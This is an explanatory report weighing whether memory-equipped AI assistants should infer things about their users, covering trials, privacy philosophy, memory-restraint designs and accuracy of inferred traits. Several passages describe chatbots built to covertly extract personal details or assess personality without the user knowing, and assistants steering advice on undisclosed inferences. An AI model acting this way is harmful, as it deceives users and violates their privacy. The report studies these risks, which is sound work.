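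Current lifelogging software both stores a person's records and offers information from them unprompted. *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares what a person is saying now with what they recorded earlier, and offers whatever they have left out. The researchers tested it on pairs of stories in which people described an experience and then described it again later. In one pair, the second account of a trip to the zoo omitted the seals mentioned in the first.

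The system caught 86% of the omitted events. Based on the published figures, about one in five of its reminders would have been about something the writer had mentioned. It caught only one of the 24 cases in which a later account contradicted an earlier one. The test also treats every omission as a lapse of memory, though the writer may have left an event out because they found it dull.

One hope for health assistants is that they will find patterns in fitness-tracker data that the wearer would miss. In *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data*, Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani (2026) linked 52 measures, such as sleep and activity, in a network. The strength of each link depends on general medical knowledge, patterns across many people and the wearer's own history. When the wearer asks an open question, such as why they feel stressed, the software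 favours linked measures that have recently been unusual for them.

Language models and human raters preferred the system's answers to those of simpler methods about 70% of the time. However, a language model wrote the 10,341 questions from the stored data of 40 people. None of those people asked a question or acted on an answer, so the result shows that the answers were better but not whether they improved anyone's health.

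### Trials with real users

The most enthusiastic users in these studies were five people who tried Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built. Gumbo takes regular screenshots of a person's computer, turns them into claims about the person, each with a confidence score, and offers help unasked. It observed the participants for one day and then made suggestions for four days. One participant was about to move across the country with a roommate. Gumbo inferred their budget and moving date, planned a schedule backwards from that date and found removal services, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English.

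Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of the five wanted to keep Gumbo. Another fifth were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. The trial had no comparison group, and the participants all knew the researchers or knew someone who did. Still, the moving plan is a better argument for inference than the camera, because Gumbo had to combine many records to identify a need that the user hadn't mentioned.

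Some participants also used Gumbo's claims to think about themselves. One felt "so validated" by the suggestion that unread emails were causing stress. Another wanted to hide claims about their abilities, even true ones.

Larger trials with comparison groups have been less encouraging. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no memory, another had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and the third had a profile based on a long survey about their personality, hobbies and life events.

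People rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but not as more useful or more competent. Ratings of usefulness rose at much the same rate in all three groups over the five days.

That shared rise shows why trials without a comparison group are hard to interpret. In one such trial, reported in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion called PAIR for two weeks. Their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 to 5.14, and their opening messages became about a third shorter. PAIR's memory may have saved them effort, but they may also have learned how much they needed to tell it, or grown tired of typing.

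The design of the DeepMind trial may have made it hard for memory to help. The researchers chose the topics, five days gave the assistant little to remember, and general advice on setting boundaries with a friend may be good enough. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a better test, which uses people's own questions. Its 87 participants used ChatGPT to extract a profile of themselves from their chats, including inferred preferences on ten topics, and added recent events by hand. They then compared two answers to questions they had really asked, one written with nine of their memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

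| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gaps in the first two rows are too small to mean much, since ten participants who repeated some comparisons three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time. The model mattered more. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 60% to 31%. Memory seems to help when the model uses it well, but these results don't show that knowing more about people helps them in general.

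Defenders of inference can reasonably point out that this study left out questions that depended on earlier conversations, so it would probably have excluded one about "my underwater photography setup". The researchers also showed participants only the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory had changed the answer most. The results are therefore weak evidence about the questions for which people need memory most, and about the many for which it makes hardly any difference.

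When participants in the same study clearly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging the same pairs, chose it 67% of the time. A company that tested its assistant with such a judge would overestimate how much its users like personalised answers. When OpenAI announced its new memory system, it didn't report whether users did better with it.

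More memory doesn't necessarily make people happier with an assistant. Sumida and colleagues randomly varied how much Luke could draw on, from a short summary of past chats to everything the user had written. The model's accuracy on factual questions in standard memory tests rose from 20% to 70%, but average satisfaction barely changed. Even the most limited version had the summary, so the study didn't compare memory with no memory.

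Ratings seemed to depend on how Luke used what it remembered. When users referred to an earlier chat, they rated the session 0.56 standard deviations higher if Luke picked up the reference than if it didn't (48 sessions). When Luke raised an old topic at a bad moment, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's average (eight sessions). These samples are small, but the results fit the tyre and camera examples, where the user had a problem and the memory helped to solve it.

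According to Akbulut and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred models further trained on users' preferences to both ordinary models and models given personal information in the prompt. This supports learning people's tastes, but most of the assistants in this report add records to the prompt, the method people liked less.

### What the view takes for granted

The argument works only if the inferences are mostly right. When Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to check claims drawn from their last 200 emails, about 76% were correct, including all those to which the software gave its highest confidence score. That is accurate enough for suggesting tyres, but not for every situation on Google's list of known problems. The list includes suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, and planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because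 the user likes them.

More data won't always correct such errors. Woodward describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that this person loves golf, when they go there because they love their son, who plays. Another hundred photos would make the mistake look better supported.

The view also depends on people wanting these inferences. Woodward calls Personal Intelligence "a top user request", without giving figures, and participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were mostly comfortable with the inferences they rated. But someone can ask for a better assistant without wanting it to infer everything it could. Even a Gumbo participant who valued its suggestions said they would have been happier if it had asked about their experience with PowerPoint before assuming anything.

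Finally, this view depends on the company's interests matching the user's. Google doesn't train its models directly on Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but according to Venkatachary it does train on prompts, answers and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce them. An inference made to help one user therefore also helps Google improve its product. Woodward considers it an advantage that the data "already lives at Google", because users don't have to send it anywhere else. This also gives users a reason not to switch to a rival that would have to start with no data about them.

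Shaikh and colleagues also want assistants to understand their users, but they recommend keeping the resulting profile on the person's own computer or on private servers, not with a company. Others could use the profile for advertising, persuasion or surveillance. In their trials, the models ran on servers that only the research team could access, and participants still had to trust the researchers personally. One participant told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

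## The view that inference itself harms the person

Critics of inference object to an assistant working out things a person never said, even if the company keeps its users' profiles perfectly safe. The assistant's conclusions may reveal what someone chose to keep quiet, mix parts of a life the person keeps apart, or tie the person to a description that is out of date or was never true. They also expect companies to collect more than users need, because companies profit from knowing more.

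### Learning what someone chose not to say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) brought language models into this debate with an experiment on Reddit, a discussion site where people usually write under made-up names. It examined what a model could infer from any text someone gave it, whereas earlier researchers studying privacy in language models had mostly worried that a model might repeat private text from its training data. In one example, a person complains about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

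The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public profiles and labelled the profiles by hand for age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of, then asked nine models to guess the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). For location it scored 86.2%, even though it had to name the place rather than pick from a list.

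After the researchers anonymised the comments with a commercial tool that removed places, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool roughly halved GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest labels, where people had more or less stated the answer. On labels that took some reasoning, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

However, the researchers decided the "correct" answers themselves, without asking the Reddit users. They labelled only what they could work out, and their 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of the possible ones (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The result shows that GPT-4 could usually find what a careful reader would find, but not that it could discover the income of anyone who posts on Reddit.

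*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that the risk isn't unique to language models, which only speed it up. But the speed matters. The researchers who labeled the 520 profiles spent about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, and few strangers would spend that long on someone's old comments. They estimated that a model was 240 times as fast and cost a hundredth as much, so it could finish them all in about half an hour.

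Later researchers have extended this kind of inference to images, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), and have looked for defences. People who try to remove revealing details from their own messages often give up because it is tedious. They also struggle to predict what a model could infer, as Monteiro and colleagues report from earlier research. Software may do better. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions before they go to ChatGPT. They report that over 94% of the reworded questions kept roughly the same meaning but no longer allowed the sensitive inference.

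The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson think an inference can wrong the person it is about, because people give up their privacy only over what they meant to make public. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to encourage donations to research. She doesn't realise that it reveals a rare genetic disorder she has kept secret. A researcher named Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think Brian wrongs Annabel by making the inference, even before he tells anyone.

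The best reply comes from Mainz (2022), who argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom realises that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith would rather he didn't know. It is hard to see what Tom has done wrong. Mainz adds that Rumbold and Wilson's view would create absurd duties. A man who knows which pickup trucks Republicans tend to drive might have to look away when his neighbour parks, in case he can't help guessing how the neighbour votes.

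This seems right about friends and neighbours, but it is less reassuring about assistants. Mainz concedes in a footnote that Tom might have acted illegitimately if, when he asked about the dialysis, he had known what the answer would reveal, that Smith didn't realise this, and that Smith would mind. A company that runs an assistant knows far better than its users what their chats reveal. Staab and colleagues simulated an extreme case, a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's home, age and sex. Another model played the user and was told not to reveal these details, but the chatbot still guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Ordinary assistants aren't secretly instructed to extract personal details, but their users may be just as unaware of what they are revealing.

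Tom also can't help having the thought, whereas a company chooses to run background synthesis and keep the results. Mainz would say that using a computer makes no difference to whether the inference is legitimate. But his principle covers only the inference, not whether the company may store it and use it in later answers.

### Information from one part of life in another

Patients expect doctors to infer illnesses from their symptoms, and doctors have a duty to keep those inferences confidential. Expectations like these are the basis of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) contrasts it with the idea that privacy means secrecy or control. People lose no privacy when they tell the tax office what they earn, but they do when friends pass on details of their troubled marriages.

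Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. The terms might be that the recipient keeps it in confidence, pays for it or has the person's consent. A change in any of the five can break a norm. For instance, people can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through a street camera, even if the camera shows only what any passer-by could see, as its defenders say.

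A practice that breaks an established norm can still be justified. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the norm, then asks who would gain or lose from the new practice, how it would affect wider values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality spares patients embarrassment and also serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away.

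She then applies the theory to inferred information. The American store chain Target analysed purchases to work out which of its customers were pregnant. Companies tend to reason that if they are allowed to know about someone's vitamin purchases, they are also allowed to know whatever those purchases reveal. Nissenbaum compares this to saying that a fertiliser bomb is acceptable because each of its ingredients is. If she is right, Mainz can't rely on his premise that harmless steps always lead to a harmless result. But her comparison doesn't show that inference is generally wrong, since a bomb has few good uses and knowledge of a pregnancy has many. She concludes only that an inference needs to be judged separately from the information behind it.

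Suppose a user called Martin tells his assistant in March that his new epilepsy tablets make him tired, and asks whether the tiredness will pass. In June he asks whether to apply for a job managing a busy team. The assistant recommends a less demanding job and doesn't say why.

Four of Nissenbaum's five features changed between March and June, and only the subject of the information, Martin, stayed the same. He sent the information himself in March, but the memory system supplied it in June. The assistant received it in March while acting as a source of health information, and in June while acting as a careers adviser. A remark about side effects became a judgement about his stamina. Martin made the remark to get an answer about his tablets, and the software reused it without asking him.

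The advice might keep Martin out of a job that would exhaust him, or it might lead him to miss a promotion because of a side effect that wore off in April. He can't judge the advice properly without knowing what it is based on, and he would probably think it unfair if an employer ruled him out for the same reason. If he finds out how the assistant used his remark, he may stop asking it about his health, which would defeat the purpose of the first conversation. Under contextual integrity, it is hard to defend the assistant using the remark without telling him. The assistant could avoid much of the objection by mentioning the tiredness and asking whether it was still a problem.

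One reply is that nobody new has learned anything, since the assistant only told Martin what it had worked out from his own information. If he asked his wife about the job, she would think of the tablets too, and he would hardly accuse her of violating his privacy. Nissenbaum can answer that a recipient is defined by its role, so a health adviser and a careers adviser are different recipients even if one program fills both roles. But that assumes people think of their assistant as several advisers, and some may think of it more like a spouse. Nissenbaum admits that new technology can make it impossible to find an established norm. She now thinks her theory may also need a sixth feature, how the information is used, which would describe Martin's case more directly.

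The evidence from users supports her emphasis on who receives information more than the claim that inference is harmful in itself. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, even ChatGPT users who said they were very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with OpenAI making and using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having those inferences. Some were happy for an accurate inference to exist as long as they could restrict who used it.

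Defenders of inference can also point out that anyone who dislikes it can switch memory off. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that choices like this aren't enough because they assume people can understand everything relevant when they agree. When Martin turned memory on, he couldn't have known that a question about tablets would affect his career advice. If he switched it off, he would lose the useful records along with the intrusive ones. Still, people who know roughly what memory does and keep it on have given some kind of consent, and it would be patronising to ignore it.

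### Being held to a description

People influence how others see them by choosing what to say and do in front of them. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that automated inference takes away some of this control, because people can't predict what impression their behaviour will give. Few people expect the way they click around a website to affect their credit rating. Wachter and Mittelstadt want a "right on how to be seen", similar to Europe's right to be forgotten.

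Some of the descriptions are labels that the people described have probably never heard of, so they wouldn't think to dispute them. Nissenbaum mentions "Rural everlasting", which data brokers invented for older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. Companies can use this label to decide who sees which offers and prices.

An assistant's description of a person may also reinforce itself. If the assistant has recorded that Martin tires easily, it may suggest quieter jobs. He may then ask about those jobs, and his questions will look like more evidence that he wants a quiet life. Because ChatGPT's old memories seem to influence the new ones it saves, an early mistake could be hard to correct.

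Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right that would require a company to justify an inference about a person before using it widely. The company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. The right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions.

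One memory in Dash and colleagues' sample is about a user's fear of failure. A conversation in which someone was looking for comfort may not be an acceptable basis for a lasting record. The memory might be relevant to career coaching but not to booking a holiday. If it came from one bad evening, it isn't reliable. An inference would have to meet all three requirements, so a company couldn't defend it just by showing that it was true.

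A claim like this is also difficult to challenge. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish between verifiable inferences, such as that Jessie owns her home, and unverifiable ones, such as that Jade will default on a loan within five years. Jessie can produce a document to show whether she owns her home, but Jade can only offer more information and try to persuade the company, which could keep its opinion even under the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. A user described as afraid of failure would be in Jade's position.

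Wachter and Mittelstadt were thinking mainly of decisions about loans, insurance and jobs, where a company draws the same few inferences about everyone. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring, which required sound methods and relevant data and banned predictions based only on someone's address. An assistant produces new claims for each user. No company could justify every claim in advance, but it could perhaps justify kinds of claims, for example by explaining what evidence it requires before recording anything about a user's mental health.

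Family and friends also hold people to old descriptions. A mother may still think of her grown son as shy, and her mind is probably harder to change than a profile. But the son knows what she thinks and can spend time with people who see him differently. A user may not know what an assistant's profile of them contains, and the assistant can use it in every new conversation.

There is less evidence that people come to resemble their profiles, or change their behaviour to avoid being profiled. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite research on self-censorship among American writers and Wikipedia users under government surveillance. A government can punish people in ways that an assistant can't, so that research only weakly supports a similar effect with AI assistants.

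### What companies gain from knowing more

There might be good reasons for Martin's assistant to remember his tablets, but the company behind it also has its own reasons. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Facebook's owner, Meta, compares AI companies with the social media companies she has studied for nearly a decade. In an introduction to the essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalls a story about Facebook identifying moments when users felt worthless and selling that information to advertisers. An advertiser could then offer beauty products to a teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie. Toner expects AI companies to keep pursuing personalisation to make their products more useful and to lock users in.

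Bogen describes two commercial pressures on AI companies. They need a great deal of money for computing, which tempts them to profit from what they know about users. Their models are also fairly interchangeable, so a user might leave whenever a rival releases a better one. Stored knowledge of the user makes leaving harder, so even a company that sells no advertising has a reason to collect more. Bogen doubts that good intentions will withstand these pressures. At social media companies, she says, measures of engagement still largely determine what people see, despite research on alternatives and the efforts of the companies' own responsible-AI teams.

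Events so far fit her prediction but don't prove it. ChatGPT has saved most of its memories without being asked, and according to Monteiro and colleagues, OpenAI has introduced adverts based on the content of conversations. But users may have welcomed many of those memories, so the unrequested saving doesn't show that ChatGPT collected more than was good for them.

The comparison with social media is also imperfect. A social media company earns money for as long as a user scrolls, whereas an AI company pays for the computing power used in every answer. A subscriber who gets a good answer and leaves may therefore be more profitable than one who chats all evening. This difference weakens the comparison for users' time but not for their data, and it matters less for free users who see adverts.

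Competition might also restrain companies, since people can stop using an assistant they find intrusive. But users can react only to what they notice, and they don't see most inferences.

Doctors also earn money from what they know about their patients, and societies have responded by requiring licences and confidentiality, not by banning diagnosis. Bogen's argument supports similar limits on AI companies, but it doesn't show that inference is harmful in itself. If Martin's profile stayed on his own computer, where no company could reach it, most of her objection would disappear, though his assistant could still steer him away from the job without telling him why.

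## The view that assistants should infer but use the results selectively

Supporters of a middle view argue that inferring something about a person is separate from acting on it, and that most of the trouble comes from acting on it at the wrong moment. They want assistants to show the tact of a friend who knows Martin has epilepsy but doesn't bring it up when he asks which film to see.

Many researchers who study over-personalisation take this view. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) assume that assistants will store people's preferences, and ask when an answer should use them. Google accepts part of the argument too. Venkatachary admits that Gemini can rely too heavily on what it has inferred, a fault the company calls "tunnel vision". If a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, Gemini may suggest only running socks. Gemini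 has correctly inferred that the user runs, but the user may need socks for the office.

Supporters of the middle view accept contextual integrity's claim that the setting matters, but they reject Rumbold and Wilson's claim that an inference can be wrong in itself.

### Three points of restraint

A system can hold back when it writes a record, when it selects records for a request, and when it composes the answer.

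When an assistant stores a fact, it can give the record an expiry date. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, contrast having had a bagel for breakfast, which is outdated the next day, with working as a teacher, which may stay true for years. Most facts are harder to date. In the 909 invented life histories they used, the content of a fact explained at most 36% of the variation in how long it lasted, because the same fact can be temporary for one person and permanent for another. "I'm staying with my sister" could mean a weekend or two years. Their system therefore also uses the person's history to decide whether to store a fact, how firmly and for how long. In tests where the correct answer about an expired fact was "Unknown", it answered 56% of questions correctly, averaged over five kinds of fact, compared with 50% for a system that looks up stored text.

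A simpler rule, which *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) borrows from earlier work, lets memories fade unless the assistant uses them:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains, t is the number of days since its last use, and S is its strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The software deletes a memory when R falls below a set level. After a week without use, a memory that the assistant has used four times has an R of 0.25, while one it has never used has an R of 0.001. This rule would keep a user's frequently mentioned coffee order but delete an allergy they rarely mention.

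A system can also be designed not to store some kinds of information at all. Anthropic's Claude leaves sensitive topics out of its memory by default, according to SiliconANGLE, and never saves some subjects. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, publishes memory instructions for models not to save passing remarks such as "I'm running late" or one-time requests such as "Find me a recipe". Such a rule would address the complaint of a participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study, who objected that they had asked only once. But each of Hannah's questions about lunch was also a one-time request, and a system that discarded them all could not have detected a habit.

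The system can keep areas of life apart when it selects records. Martin's remark about his tablets would then be available for questions about health but not about careers. This rule is easy to understand and check, but it can be dangerous. If Martin asked about a job driving a delivery van, the assistant would advise him without taking his epilepsy into account. To be workable, the rule would need exceptions for safety, or the assistant would have to ask Martin before using a record from another area.

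Google instead separates general questions, which Gemini answers without personal data, from personal ones. Retrieving the records closest in meaning to the question does little to limit how much an assistant uses its memories. *OP-Bench* found that memory systems return records even when none is relevant, and that a close match can still mislead the model.

The system can apply a relevance test when it composes the answer. *PersistBench* (2026), which examines when assistants should disregard what they remember, includes two opposite instructions. The strict one is to use a memory "ONLY when it is strictly necessary to answer correctly", and the permissive one is that "a personalized response is always better than a generic one". Neither suits the person looking for running shoes, who could get a correct answer without memories but would probably prefer one that considered their favourite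 brands.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also says the assistant should not make unsolicited personal comments, such as telling someone who wants the weather forecast that the day is perfect for a person with their sense of style. The assistant also should not suggest recipes from a culture it has guessed from the user's clothes.

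Not recording something protects people better than withholding it later, because a record that doesn't exist can't affect an answer. But when the system decides what to record, it knows least about what the person will need. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, therefore keep everything and decide what to use only when a question arrives. Their software picks out the relevant facts and sets aside any that newer ones have replaced. It leaves someone's old employer out of an answer about their current job, but can use it if they ask about their previous one. When Li and Li had the model organise its memories before it saw the question, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on three tests.

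### RPEval: when a preference should count

Feng and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Huawei built RPEval, a test of how well models judge whether a stored preference is relevant to a question. Each item pairs a question with a preference and a label for how the answer should treat it. "Ignore" means the preference should have no effect. "Support" means the answer should take it into account but may also include general suggestions. "Dominate" means the answer must follow it. If someone asks for a restaurant, a liking for spicy food is labelled Support and being vegetarian is labelled Dominate. If they ask for something to read, a love of the colour blue is labelled Ignore.

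The researchers wrote 20 everyday scenarios and had GPT-4.1 expand the list to 100. The scenarios include planning a family trip and buying a present for a pet. GPT-4.1 then wrote about 800 short questions that didn't mention any preference. For each question, it invented preferences to fit each label, which produced about 15,000 items. It scored these on whether the label was reasonable, whether the person would have had the preference in mind, and whether the preference matched the focus of the question. The finished dataset has 8,255 items, of which 5,012 are labelled Ignore.

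Two people independently labelled about 1,000 of the items. If either disagreed with GPT-4.1, the researchers showed that person the model's reasoning, and kept the item only if the person then accepted the model's label. This left 953 items for testing. The process removes mistakes, but it also removes cases on which thoughtful people disagree, which are often the ones where tact is hardest.

The researchers examined 100 failures in written answers from RPEval and 100 from a large commercial assistant that they don't name, and identified five types of error.

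| Error | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Covers only what fits the preference | A parent who likes high-protein food asks for vegetable dishes for a child and gets chicken rolls and beef salad |
| Redundant information | Mixes personal and general advice when the user wants only one | A user who likes elegant tableware asks what to pack for camping with a dog, and the list includes a small vase |
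| Under-personalisation | Leaves out a preference that matters | A user who dislikes films over two hours gets three that the assistant itself lists as longer |
| Low feasibility | Gives impractical advice | A user who likes challenging routes asks for a family drive and gets a gravel road and a hike on a wild section of the Great Wall |
| Verbose generation | Dwells on the preference | A keen gamer asks for crafts to calm a restless child and is also told to explain how gaming takes concentration |

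Under-personalisation was rare. When the right label was Ignore, people chose it 86% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose it only 6% to 38% of the time, even though their prompt included an instruction to decide whether the preference applied. Newer models have since surpassed all four.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The models' written answers to an ordinary prompt support this, since the small Qwen model correctly ignored a preference in 46% of cases and the three larger models did so in 2% to 7%. But when the models only had to choose a label, Qwen did worst.

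One likely cause is that a model tends to reuse words already in its prompt. In one case, a user wanted a present for a moody cat, and the stored preference was for a lively home and frequent reunions. Including the preference in the prompt made words such as "lively" and "reunion" much more likely to appear in the answer. A record may therefore be hard for a model to disregard once the software has supplied it, which is a reason for the software to be sparing when it selects records.

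### RP-Reasoner: what the wording implies

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the use of memory as a problem of working out what a speaker means. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people say only as much as they need to and leave the listener to fill in the rest. In the paper's opening example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and an ordinary assistant recommends fast tracks. RP-Reasoner weighs each possible intention with Bayes' rule:

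P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is what the user wants done with the preference (Ignore, Support or Dominate), q is the question and m is the stored memory. P(q | i, m) is how likely someone with that intention is to word the question this way. It favours Ignore, because a person who wanted their usual music at bedtime would probably have asked for something with a beat. P(i | m) is how likely someone with this preference is to have that intention. It also favours Ignore, because few people want a strong rhythm when they are trying to sleep.

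The software has a language model rank the three intentions on each term instead of calculating these probabilities. It then adds each intention's two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total. If Ignore and Support each rank first on one term and second on the other, both total 3 and the software chooses between them at random. Finally, it tells the model which intention to follow when writing the answer.

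Wording alone would be a poor guide to what the person looking for running shoes wants. When the researchers tested the two terms separately, the term based on wording made the model more cautious about using memories, and the term based on likely intentions made it less cautious.

When each question came with one preference, RP-Reasoner raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at choosing labels from 51% to 77%. Choosing labels by how similar the preference and question were in meaning was 36% accurate, barely better than guessing among three options. RP-Reasoner also raised the share of GPT-4.1's written answers that correctly ignored an irrelevant preference from 6% to 70%.

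The researchers also tested written answers with several preferences in the prompt. On average across the four models, the share of preferences that an answer treated correctly rose from 41% to 55%. The severity of errors, which GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 5, fell from 3.2 to 2.3. The method costs roughly twice as much to run as asking the model to reason step by step.

Nearly all of that gain came from questions where every stored preference was irrelevant. On those, the share of GPT-4.1's answers that treated every preference correctly rose from 0% to 63%. When one to three relevant preferences were mixed in with irrelevant ones, the share was 1% with or without RP-Reasoner, and no model got above 4%. When GPT-4.1 only had to label the mixed preferences, it got them all right 20% of the time, so part of the difficulty is writing an answer that follows the labels. This is a serious weakness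 because a real user's memory is usually mixed.

Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner fixed about 80% of the failures they had collected from the commercial assistant. But an ordinary prompt already treated every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, and adding a plain instruction to decide whether preferences were relevant lowered that to 13%. RP-Reasoner reached 73%. This test included only cases in which the assistant had failed, so it didn't measure whether RP-Reasoner would spoil answers that were already good.

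### Objections to selective use

Even if an assistant never mentions an inference, a thief could steal it, a court could order the company to hand it over, or the company could sell it. Li and Li's design is especially exposed to these risks because it keeps facts even after newer ones have replaced them.

Supporters can reply that a system could make an inference only when it needs one to answer a question, and then discard the result. A thief would find Martin's chat about tablets but no note that he lacks stamina. However, anyone who had the chat could easily make the same inference. Deleting the original messages may not help either. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user wants an assistant to forget that they live in Paris, but later messages still reveal the location after the first ones are deleted. Selective use can't answer this objection unless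 the company also limits what it stores.

Critics also object that the company decides what counts as relevant. A travel company's assistant could treat a customer's recent bonus as relevant to which hotel it recommends, and the customer would see only a helpful suggestion. Publishing the rules would help outsiders object, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues for a "clear public framework" of this kind. But people would still need a way to check whether the model followed the rules.

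Even RPEval relies on specialists to judge relevance. Developers of the commercial assistant helped to set its standards, and nobody judged answers based on their own memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead trains a scoring model on participants' choices between answers to their own questions. The model predicted clear preferences 73% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2 acting as a judge. It favoured answers whose assumptions about the user were well supported by the memories, but its two strongest signals were extra headings and greater length. A company that trained an assistant on these scores might get longer answers instead of more tactful ones. The paper also warns that predicting what people prefer is not the same as getting their consent to keep the data.

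Finally, an assistant can tactfully avoid mentioning a memory that still influences its advice. Martin can at least dispute advice that begins "since you have epilepsy", but an assistant could recommend an easier job without giving that reason and still comply with OpenAI's rule against unprompted personal comments. RPEval rightly penalises answers that dwell on an irrelevant preference, but it doesn't reward answers for disclosing a memory that changed the advice.

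Supporters can reply that an assistant could keep personal remarks out of its answer and separately list the memories it used. Woodward says Gemini will try to explain which connected information it used, and that users can have it answer again without personalisation. Martin could then compare career advice with and without personalisation, but only if he thought to ask for the second answer.

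## How accurate are inferred traits and attributes?

People who want assistants to infer freely and people who want them to use inferences tactfully both assume that the inferences are mostly right. If Martin's tiredness wore off in April, an assistant that still assumes he is tired will give him bad career advice, however tactful it is.

In most tests, language models infer things about people more accurately than chance. The margin depends heavily on what the model has read and how researchers score the inferences.

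### How researchers keep score

Researchers can check inferred facts, such as age, by asking each person and counting how often the model is right. For a trait, they usually compare the model's estimate with the person's answers to a questionnaire. Most questionnaires cover the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel low, and some researchers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability.

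If the model and the questionnaire both give scores, researchers report the correlation between them. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that the model places a person in the correct half of the population, above or below average, about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation shows only whether the model ranks people in the right order, so a model that rated everyone as far too anxious could still have a perfect correlation.

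Other researchers sort people into classes, such as low, medium and high, and report the share the model gets right. That share needs to be compared with two baselines. Random guessing among three classes is right a third of the time, but if 55% of people are in the medium class, a program that always answers "medium" is right 55% of the time. A model with 58% accuracy is therefore much better than random guessing but only three percentage points better than always answering "medium".

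The questionnaire can be wrong too. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* points out that self-reports depend on how well people know themselves and can be biased. For example, someone may consider himself easy-going when nobody else does. In a short questionnaire with only two questions per trait, one odd answer can also change a score a lot. So when a model and a questionnaire disagree, the model may be right, but a company can't use that possibility to defend its model unless it has a better standard to test the model against.

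### Personality from ordinary chats

An early experiment showed how much the accuracy of inferred traits depends on a chatbot's instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot and had each person send it 15 messages. The first version was instructed to assess the user's Big Five traits without letting the user know. The second was instructed to get to know the user, as if meeting them for the first time. The third was told only that it was a helpful assistant, which was a common default. GPT-4 then scored the transcripts, and the researchers compared its scores with those from a 60-item questionnaire.

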